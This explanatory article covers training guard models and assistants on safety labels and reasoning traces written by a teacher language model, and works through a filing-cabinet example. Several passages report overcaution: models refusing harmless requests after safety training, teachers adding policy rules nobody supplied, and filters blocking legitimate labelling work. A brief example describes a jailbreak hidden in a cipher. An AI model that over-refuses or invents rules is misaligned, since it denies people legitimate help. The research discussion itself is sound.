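# Using a strong language model to label and explain safety training data

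## What it means for one model to annotate safety data for another

Language models learn to recognise harmful requests, and to respond to them safely, from large collections of labelled examples. People used to do the labelling, but developers now often give the work to a strong language model and train a smaller or newer model on its output. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, an open safety model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to label roughly 97,000 prompts in about 7.9 hours on one 8-gigabyte graphics card. They then trained models 16 to about 2,000 times smaller to reproduce its labels.

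The teacher model writes the labels, and the student model learns from them. The teacher's simplest output is a verdict, such as safe or unsafe. The teacher may also record attribute labels, which are structured judgements about single features of an example, such as the user's intent, the type of harm, or whether a reply counts as a refusal. Many teachers also write a reasoning trace, which gives the steps that lead to the verdict.

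A gold label is whichever label the developers treat as correct, for training or for testing. It can come from people or from a model, though the term suggests a human expert. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) took the majority vote of three human annotators for its test set, but used GPT-4 to label the model-written replies in its training set. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built on that training set and used its labels, including GPT-4's teacher labels, as gold labels.

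### Guard models and assistants

The student can be either of two products. The first is a guard model, a filter that reads a request to an assistant, or the assistant's reply, and outputs a verdict for other software to act on. GuardReasoner (Liu et al.) defines this job as three yes-or-no decisions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused. Refusal needs its own label because the harm labels don't determine whether the assistant refused. Rao and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a Python process?", which means how to stop a running program. An assistant could explain the command or decline with a line about violence. Both responses are harmless, but the second fails the user and is called an over-refusal.

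Some guards have a middle grade between safe and unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. Whoever deploys the guard can run it in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe.

An assistant has to write the reply itself, and a verdict on the request is a poor guide to what the reply should contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same figures on igniting a firework material from a distance, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other more bluntly. OpenAI had trained o3 to either comply or refuse, and it gave the full working for the exercise and refused the blunt version. The paper's replacement for this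 training teaches the assistant to choose among a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a general level, and a refusal that points to something useful. A later stage of training scores each reply the model tries by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, both between 0 and 1, so a dangerous reply scores zero and an unhelpful one scores low.

### The filing-cabinet record

A user might write, "I lost the key to my filing cabinet and it's locked. How do I get it open?" This seems harmless, but it is also a request for help getting past a lock. Under the annotation scheme in *Blind Refusal* (2026), knowledge of how to defeat locks is dual-use if the method would transfer to criminal use. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), whether a model should refuse a grey-zone request depends on who made it and why. The text of this request can't establish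 either, since a burglar could type the same words.

A finished record for it might look like this.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw text | I lost the key to my filing cabinet and it's locked. How do I get it open? |
| Intent | Normal |
| Type of harm | None |
| Verdict (gold label) | Safe |
| Reasoning trace | Safe reading: the user owns the cabinet, has mislaid the key and wants the papers inside. Unsafe reading: the cabinet is someone else's and the lost key is a cover story. Deliberation: the user writes "my filing cabinet", and nothing points to another owner or to secrecy. The usual remedies would give a thief little. The safe reading has better support. |
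| Training pair for a guard model | Input: moderation instructions and the raw text. Target: the trace, then the labels and the verdict. |
| Training pair for an assistant | Input: the raw text alone. Target: brief reasoning, then an answer. Look for a code stamped on the lock and order a replacement key with it, or call a locksmith. |
| Refusal (label on the assistant's answer) | No |

The labels follow the scheme that *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses for its teacher model, GLM-5.1. The model writes its reasoning, then the intent (normal, risky or attack), then one of nine risk categories, and finally a verdict of safe, unsafe or borderline. If the verdict matches the source dataset's label, the record stays unchanged. Otherwise, GLM-5.1 judges the example three more times. If all three runs agree on a new label, a human expert confirms it or discards the record; if the runs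 disagree, the record becomes borderline. The cabinet request could plausibly be labeled borderline this way. Such conflicts are common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two of the language models it compared gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

The trace has a three-part form, which *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) adopts from an earlier guard called ARBITER. The teacher builds the strongest innocent reading and the strongest harmful one before comparing them, so that it does not settle too early on either. This seems right for a request like this one, because a trace that considered only the innocent reading would reach the same verdict without showing why the harmful reading was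 rejected.

A guard trained on traces doesn't have to write them when in use. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner does write them, and it produces about 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query, compared with 17 for a guard of the same size that Liu and colleagues trained on labels alone. DT-Guard learns from traces on part of its data but outputs only labels when in use. Islam and colleagues replace the written steps with 32 special tokens, which the student processes in a single pass and a separate component can turn back into readable text on request.

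To make the assistant's pair, Yuan and colleagues show a reasoning model the request together with the written safety policy for that kind of content, and record its reasoning and its answer. They then remove the policy from the input. The student is trained on only the request and a response produced with the policy available, so it has to learn the policy from the examples.

### How the student learns, and how developers score it

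Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters so that the target text becomes more probable given the input. For input $x$ and target tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives the word "safe" a probability of 0.6 where the verdict belongs, that token adds 0.51 to the loss. At 0.95 it adds 0.05. Every token in the target counts equally, but in a target of 260 tokens only a handful are the verdict and the rest are the teacher's prose, so the loss mostly measures how well the student reproduces the teacher's wording. To correct for this, Islam and colleagues average their guard's loss separately over the label, the phrases quoted as evidence and the formatting, then combine the three averages.

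Preference training starts instead from two answers to the same input, one better than the other. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate model that scores answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do the work of both steps. Their method, DPO, first measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer $y$ to the input $x$:

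$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before. DPO then minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the frozen copy and the rejected answer loses it. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round move it most.

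In guard training, the gold label determines which answers are preferred, so no one has to compare them by hand. Suppose a half-trained student judges the cabinet request three times and answers "safe" twice and "unsafe" once. Because the gold label is "safe", a "safe" output becomes the preferred one and the "unsafe" output the rejected one, each with the reasoning that led to it. Both GuardReasoner and DT-Guard build their pairs this way. If the student gets the request wrong every time, there is no correct output to prefer, and Liu and colleagues go back to supervised fine-tuning on a trace.

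Developers score a guard by treating "harmful" as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the guard flags. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. It flagged 4,241 of the harmful prompts and 29 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 0.993, a recall of 0.736 and an F1 of about 0.85.

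That precision depends a good deal on the test containing mostly harmful prompts. The guard raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless prompts. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the same rates would produce 74 correct flags and about 480 false ones in every 10,000 requests, a precision of roughly 13%. Precision would probably be higher in real traffic, because the test's 600 harmless prompts lean towards ones that resemble violations, like the cabinet request. But a high F1 on a test made mostly of harmful prompts is weak evidence about how often a guard will flag harmless requests.

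Scores also depend on where the gold labels come from. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not use a teacher model to label their test set. If they had, the students' scores would have measured agreement with the teacher, and the teacher's mistakes would have counted as correct answers.

### Where the method came from

The practice of training a student model on a teacher model's outputs predates chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named it distillation and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. Hinton and his colleagues trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, which they called soft targets. These contain information that a bare label lacks, such as that a picture of a BMW is far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both mistakes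 are unlikely. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against that answer.

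*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) extended model annotation to safety. It describes how Anthropic trained an assistant without any human labels for harm, using about ten written principles. A model that would help with anything answered a hostile prompt, criticised its answer against a principle, and rewrote it. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then revised its answer to call the idea an invasion of privacy and advise against it. The revised answers became fine-tuning data. In a later stage, a model replaced human raters in choosing the less harmful of two responses, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

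The use of written reasons comes from a separate line of work on arithmetic and common-sense questions. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the right answer, and repeated the cycle. On a test of common-sense questions, the model reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model about 30 times larger that was trained to answer directly. The model could not learn from questions it failed to solve, so for those the researchers showed it the correct answer, asked it for a justification, and deleted the hint before training. Similarly, GPT-4o saw the gold label before writing each of GuardReasoner's 127,000 reasoning traces.

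### Who should write the data

Developers disagree about how much of a training record, such as the filing cabinet example, an outside teacher should write. Some would let the teacher label, because a strong model with repeated votes and expert checks on the conflicts can annotate far more examples than people can, as in DT-Guard's 811,897. Others would let it explain too, because the label "safe" alone gives the student little it can apply to the next ambiguous request. A third group would let models do most of the labelling but have people decide what counts as correct. A fourth would have the student write its own data, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) propose. The aim is for the student to learn safety with less damage to its general reasoning, and without an outside teacher whose hidden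 traits it might pick up through subliminal learning.

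## The case for letting a strong model assign the labels

Developers who favour teacher labels usually begin by citing the poor state of public safety data. A team building a guard model can download dozens of datasets, but these use different categories and different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. One dataset might label the filing cabinet request as theft because it involves a lock, while another labels it harmless. A student model trained on both gets contradictory labels for nearly the same sentence.

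In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) audited the text and image datasets they had gathered for their own guard and found that many labels were based on keywords and ignored context. Few teams can pay people to reread a million items under a single written scheme. At the speed da Cruz Filho and colleagues reported for Llama Guard 3, one graphics card would process a million prompts in under four days. A teacher model can also add attribute labels that the original datasets never had, and can relabel the data if the scheme changes.

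### DT-Guard, step by step

DT-Guard applies this argument to 1,918,565 items pooled from six areas, including toxicity, bias and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). About half were prompts and half were responses. Liu and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, converted them all to one format and had GLM-5.1 annotate each one.

GLM-5.1 gives its verdict last, after its reasoning, the user's intent and the category of risk. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the verdict is based partly on the intent and category already given. This should make the three labels more consistent with each other.

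When that verdict conflicts with the dataset's original label, the label can change from unsafe to safe, or the reverse, only if all three extra runs agree with the verdict and an expert approves. Suppose the original label for the cabinet request was "unsafe" and GLM-5.1 labels it "safe". If even one extra run returns "unsafe", the record becomes "borderline", although the model labeled it safe in three of four runs.

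Nobody reviews the records on which GLM-5.1 and the original label agree. If both are wrong because of the same alarming word, the mistake stays in the data, and repeated votes from one model can all be wrong for the same reason. The expert check may also be weaker than it sounds, because the expert is asked to confirm a correction. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people in much the same position, annotating subjective material with a language model's suggestions, strongly adopted the suggested labels, enough to change the overall distribution of labels.

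After this stage, 1,121,574 items remained, or 58% of the original pool, so about 797,000 had been removed. The paper describes removing an item only when an expert rejects a proposed correction. Experts are unlikely to have rejected 797,000 corrections one by one, so some other filtering probably removed most of these items. The paper doesn't report how many checks the experts made, so we can't tell how much human judgement went into the final labels.

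Finally, the team sampled the data down to 811,897 items to keep common risks from crowding out rare ones and to keep a rough ratio of safe, unsafe and borderline items. The final set has 450,000 safe items, 317,134 unsafe and 44,763 borderline.

### What the intent labels and the reasoning add

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, training several versions of a 4-billion-parameter student and adding one ingredient at a time. The table gives average F1 over ten prompt benchmarks and seven response benchmarks, with the larger Qwen3Guard for comparison. Every version of DT-Guard outputs only labels when in use.

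| Version | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category and verdict labels only | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| With intent labels | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| With intent labels, and reasoning on every example | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| With intent labels, and reasoning on half the examples | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| With intent labels, and reasoning on all borderline examples and half the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
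| The previous version, after more fine-tuning on examples it always got wrong | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| The previous version, after preference training on examples it sometimes got wrong | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.852 | 0.863 | 0.858 |

Intent labels raise F1 by 0.005. The gain is probably small because the intent label mostly restates the verdict. "Normal" means benign intent or a safe response, "risky" means unsafe content without an attack technique, and "attack" means an unsafe prompt with one. The label adds only the distinction between risky content and attacks, and attacks make up just 1.35% of the data. The effect also varies by test. Intent labels raised F1 from 0.947 to 0.995 on prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 0.816 to 0.798 on another set, Sorry-Bench.

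Adding reasoning to every example lowers the score by 2.8 points compared with using intent labels alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in format, because the student model learns to reason before giving a verdict but then has to answer without reasoning. Concentrating the reasoning on borderline examples recovers the loss and adds 0.4 points. The largest gain, 1.4 points, comes from preference training, which relies on the gold labels.

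These results support using the teacher mainly for its labels. Without intent labels or reasoning, the student scored within a point of a guard twice its size. But Liu and colleagues never trained a student on the same items with their original labels, so the ablation can't show how much the relabelling helped. The score could be due more to the amount and variety of the data. They also report a single score for each version with no error bars, so differences of half a point may be noise.

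### Protect and the direction of the corrections

Avinash and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher for Protect, a guard that handles text, images and audio. Protect covers toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. For each item, Gemini wrote its reasoning, a label of "passed" or "failed", and a short explanation. The team then audited samples of the proposed changes and revised the process over several rounds. Unlike DT-Guard's procedure, this one doesn't require a person to approve any particular class of changes, so errors outside the audited samples stay in the data.

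The team allowed text labels to change in either direction. Image labels could change only from "passed" to "failed", so as not to lose any unsafe content. The audio clips were synthetic readings of the texts and kept the texts' labels.

Gemini disagreed with 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels. It changed 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed", as one would expect if the old labels came from keywords. It also disagreed with 20.3% of the 17,004 image labels, but most of those changes were from "failed" to "passed", which the rule for images forbids. Under that rule, only 1,353 image labels, about 8%, should have changed.

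A different teacher and dataset can produce the opposite pattern, in which the teacher labels more texts as harmful than people did. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to relabel a set of generated texts that people had already labeled as hateful or not. Its labels differed from the human ones on 13.6% of the texts, changing 748 from "not hate" to "hate" and 270 the other way. A developer has to check whether a given teacher labels too much or too little as harmful on the given data, because the student will learn the same bias and either refuse too often or miss harm.

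Protect's scores are hard to interpret because the 48,218 texts that Gemini relabelled make up both the training and test sets. On prompt injection, Protect reached 97.2% accuracy, against 85.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some of that lead could come from being better at detecting prompt injection, and some could come from having learned how Gemini judges borderline cases. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison because it had been the teacher, but it still influenced the test labels.

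They also trained four students for each category of risk, each with a different answer format. In detecting violations across all media, the student that gave only a label did best on toxicity, privacy and prompt injection. On sexism, the best student gave its label first and then an explanation, with an F1 of 90.7% against 89.6% for the label alone. Students that reasoned before answering did worse than the label-only student in all four categories. DT-Guard's explanation for a similar loss doesn't apply here, because Protect's reasoning students wrote out their reasoning when tested. After reading the students' outputs, Avinash and colleagues suspected that they were overthinking and following speculative arguments to the wrong verdict.

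### A jury in place of one teacher

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the labelling over several models. Its guard is for Chinese text, which earlier guards handled poorly because people often hide harmful meaning behind homophones, allusions and euphemisms. Four mid-sized models from Chinese organisations vote on whether each prompt is safe, and a much larger one, DeepSeek-V3.2, breaks ties. DeepSeek alone then picks one of 31 subcategories. The pipeline produced a training set of 405,007 prompts, partly drawn from existing datasets, and a test set of 51,745.

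To check the jury, three trained annotators independently labelled 1,000 prompts. They agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.888 (this statistic discounts agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). The jury matched the human consensus on 86.4% of prompts. Yu and colleagues say this approaches the reliability of human experts, and that the disagreements were mostly about obscure and evasive prompts. A guard for hidden meanings most needs to get those prompts right. The same jury labelled the test set, so a guard that always matched the human consensus would be marked wrong on about one test item in seven.

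The training data's effect on other guards is therefore better evidence for the method than CHILLGuard's best result on that test, an F1 of 89.8% against 77.4% for the strongest rival. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five existing guards on the data and tested them on two Chinese benchmarks that other researchers had built. All five improved on both, by 4 to 24 points. WildGuard, for example, went from 54.3% to 66.4% on one and from 51.3% to 64.6% on the other. Some of the improvement surely came from training on Chinese text, since several of the guards were built mainly for English. But badly wrong labels would have been unlikely to help every guard on tests with independent labels.

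### Choosing the teacher by benchmark

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose their teacher by testing several candidate guard models rather than by reputation, as developers often do. On their test set, whose labels came from outside sources, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.517. It also wrongly flagged the smallest share of harmless prompts, 6.8%. The 1-billion-parameter version hardly ever used the categories for self-harm and sensitive information, so a student could not have learned them from it.

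The winning score of 0.517 is a macro-F1, which here measures how well the teacher picks the right category out of seven, a harder task than deciding whether a prompt is safe. The researchers calculate F1 for each category and take the plain average, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. In the main evaluation, on a balanced set of 1,176 prompts, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.775 on physical harm and 0.734 on sexual content but only 0.389 on sensitive information and 0.384 on nonviolent crime. This teacher's labels are much better than 0.517 suggests if a developer needs only a safe-or-unsafe target, but they are poor for training a student to identify which rule a prompt breaks.

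Even the simple verdict has a serious flaw. Llama Guard 3 called about a quarter of the harmful prompts in the test safe. If it did the same on the training data, the student was trained on harmful prompts labeled as safe. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected two kinds of miss they could see. They added the sensitive-information label to 1,711 synthetic records full of personal details, because the teacher often missed them. They also rechecked prompts the teacher had called safe in two datasets that contain only harmful requests. They consulted the smaller Llama Guard and then the source's own label, which corrected the labels of about 150 prompts, and they dropped another 90. Removing these corrections made no measurable difference to a small test student, which isn't surprising because they affected under 3% of its data.

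The authors call the teacher a ceiling on what its students can learn. One student flagged 77.1% of harmful prompts, compared with the teacher's 73.6%, but it also flagged 10.3% of harmless ones, compared with the teacher's 4.8%. That looks more like a lower threshold for flagging than better judgement. The team's graphics card couldn't efficiently run models above 8 billion parameters, so they couldn't test whether a stronger teacher would have made better students.

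### A teacher that reads the policy

Llama Guard 3 applies categories it learned in training. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents two open models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text breaks it. OpenAI contrasts this with the usual classifier, which has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. If the policy changes, that classifier needs new labels and new training, while a developer using gpt-oss-safeguard edits the policy. A games forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day.

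This comes close to the ideal of relabelling everything under one written scheme, although the ability depends on human labels. OpenAI first built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its verdicts under a policy matched those of human experts.

The main test of gpt-oss-safeguard gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The general models they were built from scored about 32%, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies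 would score about 47%. On two public datasets, where each text gets a single verdict, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content. To limit that expense, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. Both limits suggest using such a model as a teacher. It could label a training set once under the current policy, and a cheap student model trained on those labels could then handle the traffic. Whether the student would match a classifier trained on high-quality labels would depend on how good the teacher's labels were.

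The approach also relies on the teacher actually applying the policy. Alvarez (2026), of the California Institute of Technology, calls this the hidden assumption in asking a language model to label text by a definition. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include policy language that appears neither in OpenAI's standard rules nor in the policy the developer supplied. Anyone who uses the model to write reasoning traces as well as labels would pass any invented rules on to the student.

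### Categories that don't line up

A team that uses a single set of categories still has to convert data and tests that other people labelled differently. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues reduced the 12 hazards of a public standard, AILuminate, to seven categories because some hazards had too few examples to learn from. Violent crime and weapons, for example, became "physical harm", so the label no longer shows which of the two applied. Of the 6,802 labelled test prompts, 441 had labels that fitted none of the seven categories, and the team excluded them from the scores. Nobody checked the remaining converted labels against human judgement. The team also dropped a comparison between its student models and two well-known guard models, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, because the guard models' categories didn't match its own closely enough for a fair test.

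Every model failed on one of the seven categories, harmful advice, with an F1 of about 0.20 over the whole test set. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had stretched the category beyond the standard's definition to include advice that leads to other harms, such as advice on committing a crime. Models tended to label such prompts as safe or put them in the category for the crime itself. The researchers conclude that the category is at fault, because models of very different sizes failed in the same way. The definition does look muddled, but the student models' agreement with their teacher, Llama Guard 3, adds little evidence for this. They learned from its labels, so they would have inherited its failure on this category however well it was defined.

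Schemes can also define safety differently. Yu and colleagues based theirs on Chinese regulations, and its first main category is violations of "core socialist values". One of its subcategories covers content that contains no serious errors but doesn't help the user. Many other guards would pass such content as harmless, so a low score on this subcategory may mean only that a guard follows a different rule. A teacher can apply either kind of scheme to millions of items, but people have to choose which one to use.

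### Text the teacher won't process

Safety data is full of text that commercial models are trained to avoid. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a false refusal as one where the task is legitimate and the toxic input is an expected part of it. That paper is about rewriting hate speech in neutral language, but the definition also fits labelling. *Harm or Humor* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the model declines in words and cases where the provider's filter blocks the text before the model produces anything.

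A strong model can't label data that its provider blocks it from reading, and the rate of blocks and refusals varies widely. *Harm or Humor* had blocked or empty replies on well under 1% of its samples. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), the model refused 144 of 487 hateful-meme test items, or 30%. Harmless text can set off filters too. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of logic puzzles told as stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra had no blocks.

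Researchers often label an item harmful when a model refuses to process it. The meme study and *Harm or Humor* both did this with refused or blocked items, and Liu and colleagues did much the same for closed models when they tested GuardReasoner against them. This is defensible when scoring a model that would block the content anyway. In training data it's risky, because the label then records what triggers the filter. If a filter blocked the cabinet request because it mentions getting past a lock, a harmless question would be labeled harmful and would teach the student to over-refuse. Discarding every refused item, however, probably removes many of the most harmful examples.

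Using a panel of models is a better way to deal with refusals. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five models label requests for malicious code and required three to agree. One model's provider had a filter that blocked 123 prompts, 115 of which came from a single source of 520 prompts. The other four models labelled all 123, and at least three agreed on each one. Yu and colleagues ran into refusals at an earlier stage, when they needed a model to write harmful prompts. They used a model with its safety training largely removed to write the prompts, and ordinary models to label them.

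### Licences

Many public datasets forbid commercial use, and a teacher's new labels don't lift that restriction on the text. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues recorded the licence of every row and built two training sets. One has 75,022 rows cleared for commercial use, and the other adds 22,332 that are open only to research or carry conditions on reuse. A small student trained on the larger set had almost the same macro-F1 as one trained on the commercial set (0.427 against 0.422) but gave more false alarms (19.3% against 16.7%). It clearly improved only on self-harm, where data cleared for commercial use is scarce. The researchers conclude that leaving out the restricted rows barely hurts performance, but they base this on one training run of their cheapest kind of student.

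The licence on a finished dataset or teacher also affects who can use it. Yu and colleagues are releasing CHILLGuard's data for non-commercial use only, so a company selling a Chinese-language guard couldn't train on it without separate permission. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy the model, including in commercial products.

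## The case for training on reasons a teacher has written

The label "safe" on the filing cabinet request fits many rules. A student model could learn from it that questions about office furniture are harmless, or that any request is safe if the user mentions a lost key. The trace in the record narrows down the possible rules because it lists the features that matter, such as signs of ownership and the absence of secrecy. Developers who train on traces expect a student that has learned these features to do better on new requests, such as one about a locked car. They also want a person to be able to read the reasoning when a verdict looks wrong.

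OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that training on reasons is more efficient. A model that learns only from labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and leaves the line between allowed and forbidden requests unclear. OpenAI says Constitutional AI has the same weakness, because it uses written principles to produce training data but never teaches those principles to the student. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument for their guard model, GuardReasoner. They add that guards built around a fixed list of harms struggle with new ones, whereas a guard that reasons in ordinary language can describe a harm that isn't on the list.

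### What the teacher sees and what the student sees

Teachers write traces under three conditions. In the simplest, the teacher sees only the item (the request or reply being judged) and reasons to its own verdict. DT-Guard's teacher works this way, and the pipeline compares its verdict with the dataset's label only afterwards. These label-blind traces may end in the wrong verdict, so developers need some way to catch the ones that do.

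A developer can instead give the teacher the item and a written policy. The teacher can then cite the applicable rule in its trace, but the trace is still label-blind because the policy doesn't include the item's label.

The remaining option is to show the teacher the item and its gold label, and ask for the steps that lead to that label. Every label-conditioned trace ends in the dataset's label, so none has to be discarded. But if the dataset wrongly labels the cabinet request as theft, the teacher has to argue that it is theft.

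The student's side of the training is the same in all three conditions. For an item $x$, a trace $r$ and a final verdict or reply $y$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. Neither the policy nor the gold label appears to the right of the bar, because the student receives only the item and a standard instruction, which is omitted here. The last term is usually easy to reduce, since a trace that ends with "the safe reading has better support" nearly states the verdict. The trace term is harder to reduce, because the student has to produce, from the item alone, a text that the teacher may have written with more information.

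A student can make up for the absence of the policy more easily than for the absence of the gold label. The policy stays the same over thousands of items, so the student can gradually absorb it into its parameters, whereas the gold label applies to a single item and has to be worked out each time. This can lead to label leakage, in which the trace depends on the gold label in a way the student can't reproduce in use.

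### Reasoning from a policy

OpenAI used the policy condition to train its o-series of reasoning models, without anyone having to write reasoning or answers by hand. It began with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. As in the later training for safe-completions, the model wrote its reasoning and answers with the relevant policy in its prompt, and OpenAI removed the policy before fine-tuning. A judge model, also given the policy, scored the results, and OpenAI fine-tuned only on the good ones. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same judge scored the model's new attempts.

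One of OpenAI's examples shows what the student is supposed to gain. A user asked o1 how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police couldn't find the owner. The user wrote the question in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the question, identified the attempt to trick it, recalled that the policy forbids helping users break the law, and refused. A student that had learned only which plain-English requests to refuse might well have missed this encoded request.

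OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. This is weak evidence that training on the traces helped, because the models differ in much more than their safety data and o1 reasons before it answers. The result also doesn't show whether traces from an outside teacher would help, because OpenAI trained the same model that generated the traces.

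In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested whether deliberative alignment works when the teacher and student are different models. They used seven open reasoning models as teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and six ordinary chat models as students (0.5 to 14 billion). The teachers wrote reasoning traces while able to see the policy, and Llama Guard 3 filtered the traces. The students then trained on the remaining traces without seeing the policy.

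Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. Small teachers clearly damaged the students' other abilities. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its performance on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from the smallest teacher.

The students learned to write reasoning, but some of them still gave a harmful answer after it. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. In a significant share of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, so the students could answer these prompts safely but didn't do so consistently.

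To find out where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student with a copy of itself from before the training. For a prompt and answer of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, they averaged the difference between the two models' predictions:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G_{\mathrm{FT}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, G_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big).$$

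$G_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the trained student, $G_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the earlier copy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A low average means the trained student predicted much as the earlier copy would have. Unsafe answers had lower averages than safe ones, and the gap was clearer in the models' internal activations.

Pathmanathan and Huang turned this into a filter. The student writes eight answers, and the system keeps the one whose activations least resemble the earlier copy's. The filter cut the success rate of attacks by 28%, 31% and 35% on three sets of harmful prompts, while choosing an answer at random made almost no difference. It also lowered the students' scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge. The filter's success supports the idea that unsafe behaviour survives from the original model, although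 resemblance alone doesn't prove it. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the traces and scored the final answers, so the results would miss any harmful content it can't recognise.

Policy-based traces may also make a student too quick to refuse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* that a student trained on these traces learns to associate recalling a rule with refusing. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 5.1% of harmless requests before training and 18.9% after fine-tuning on STAR-1, a public set of such traces. Its average safety score rose from 68.9% to 91.2%.

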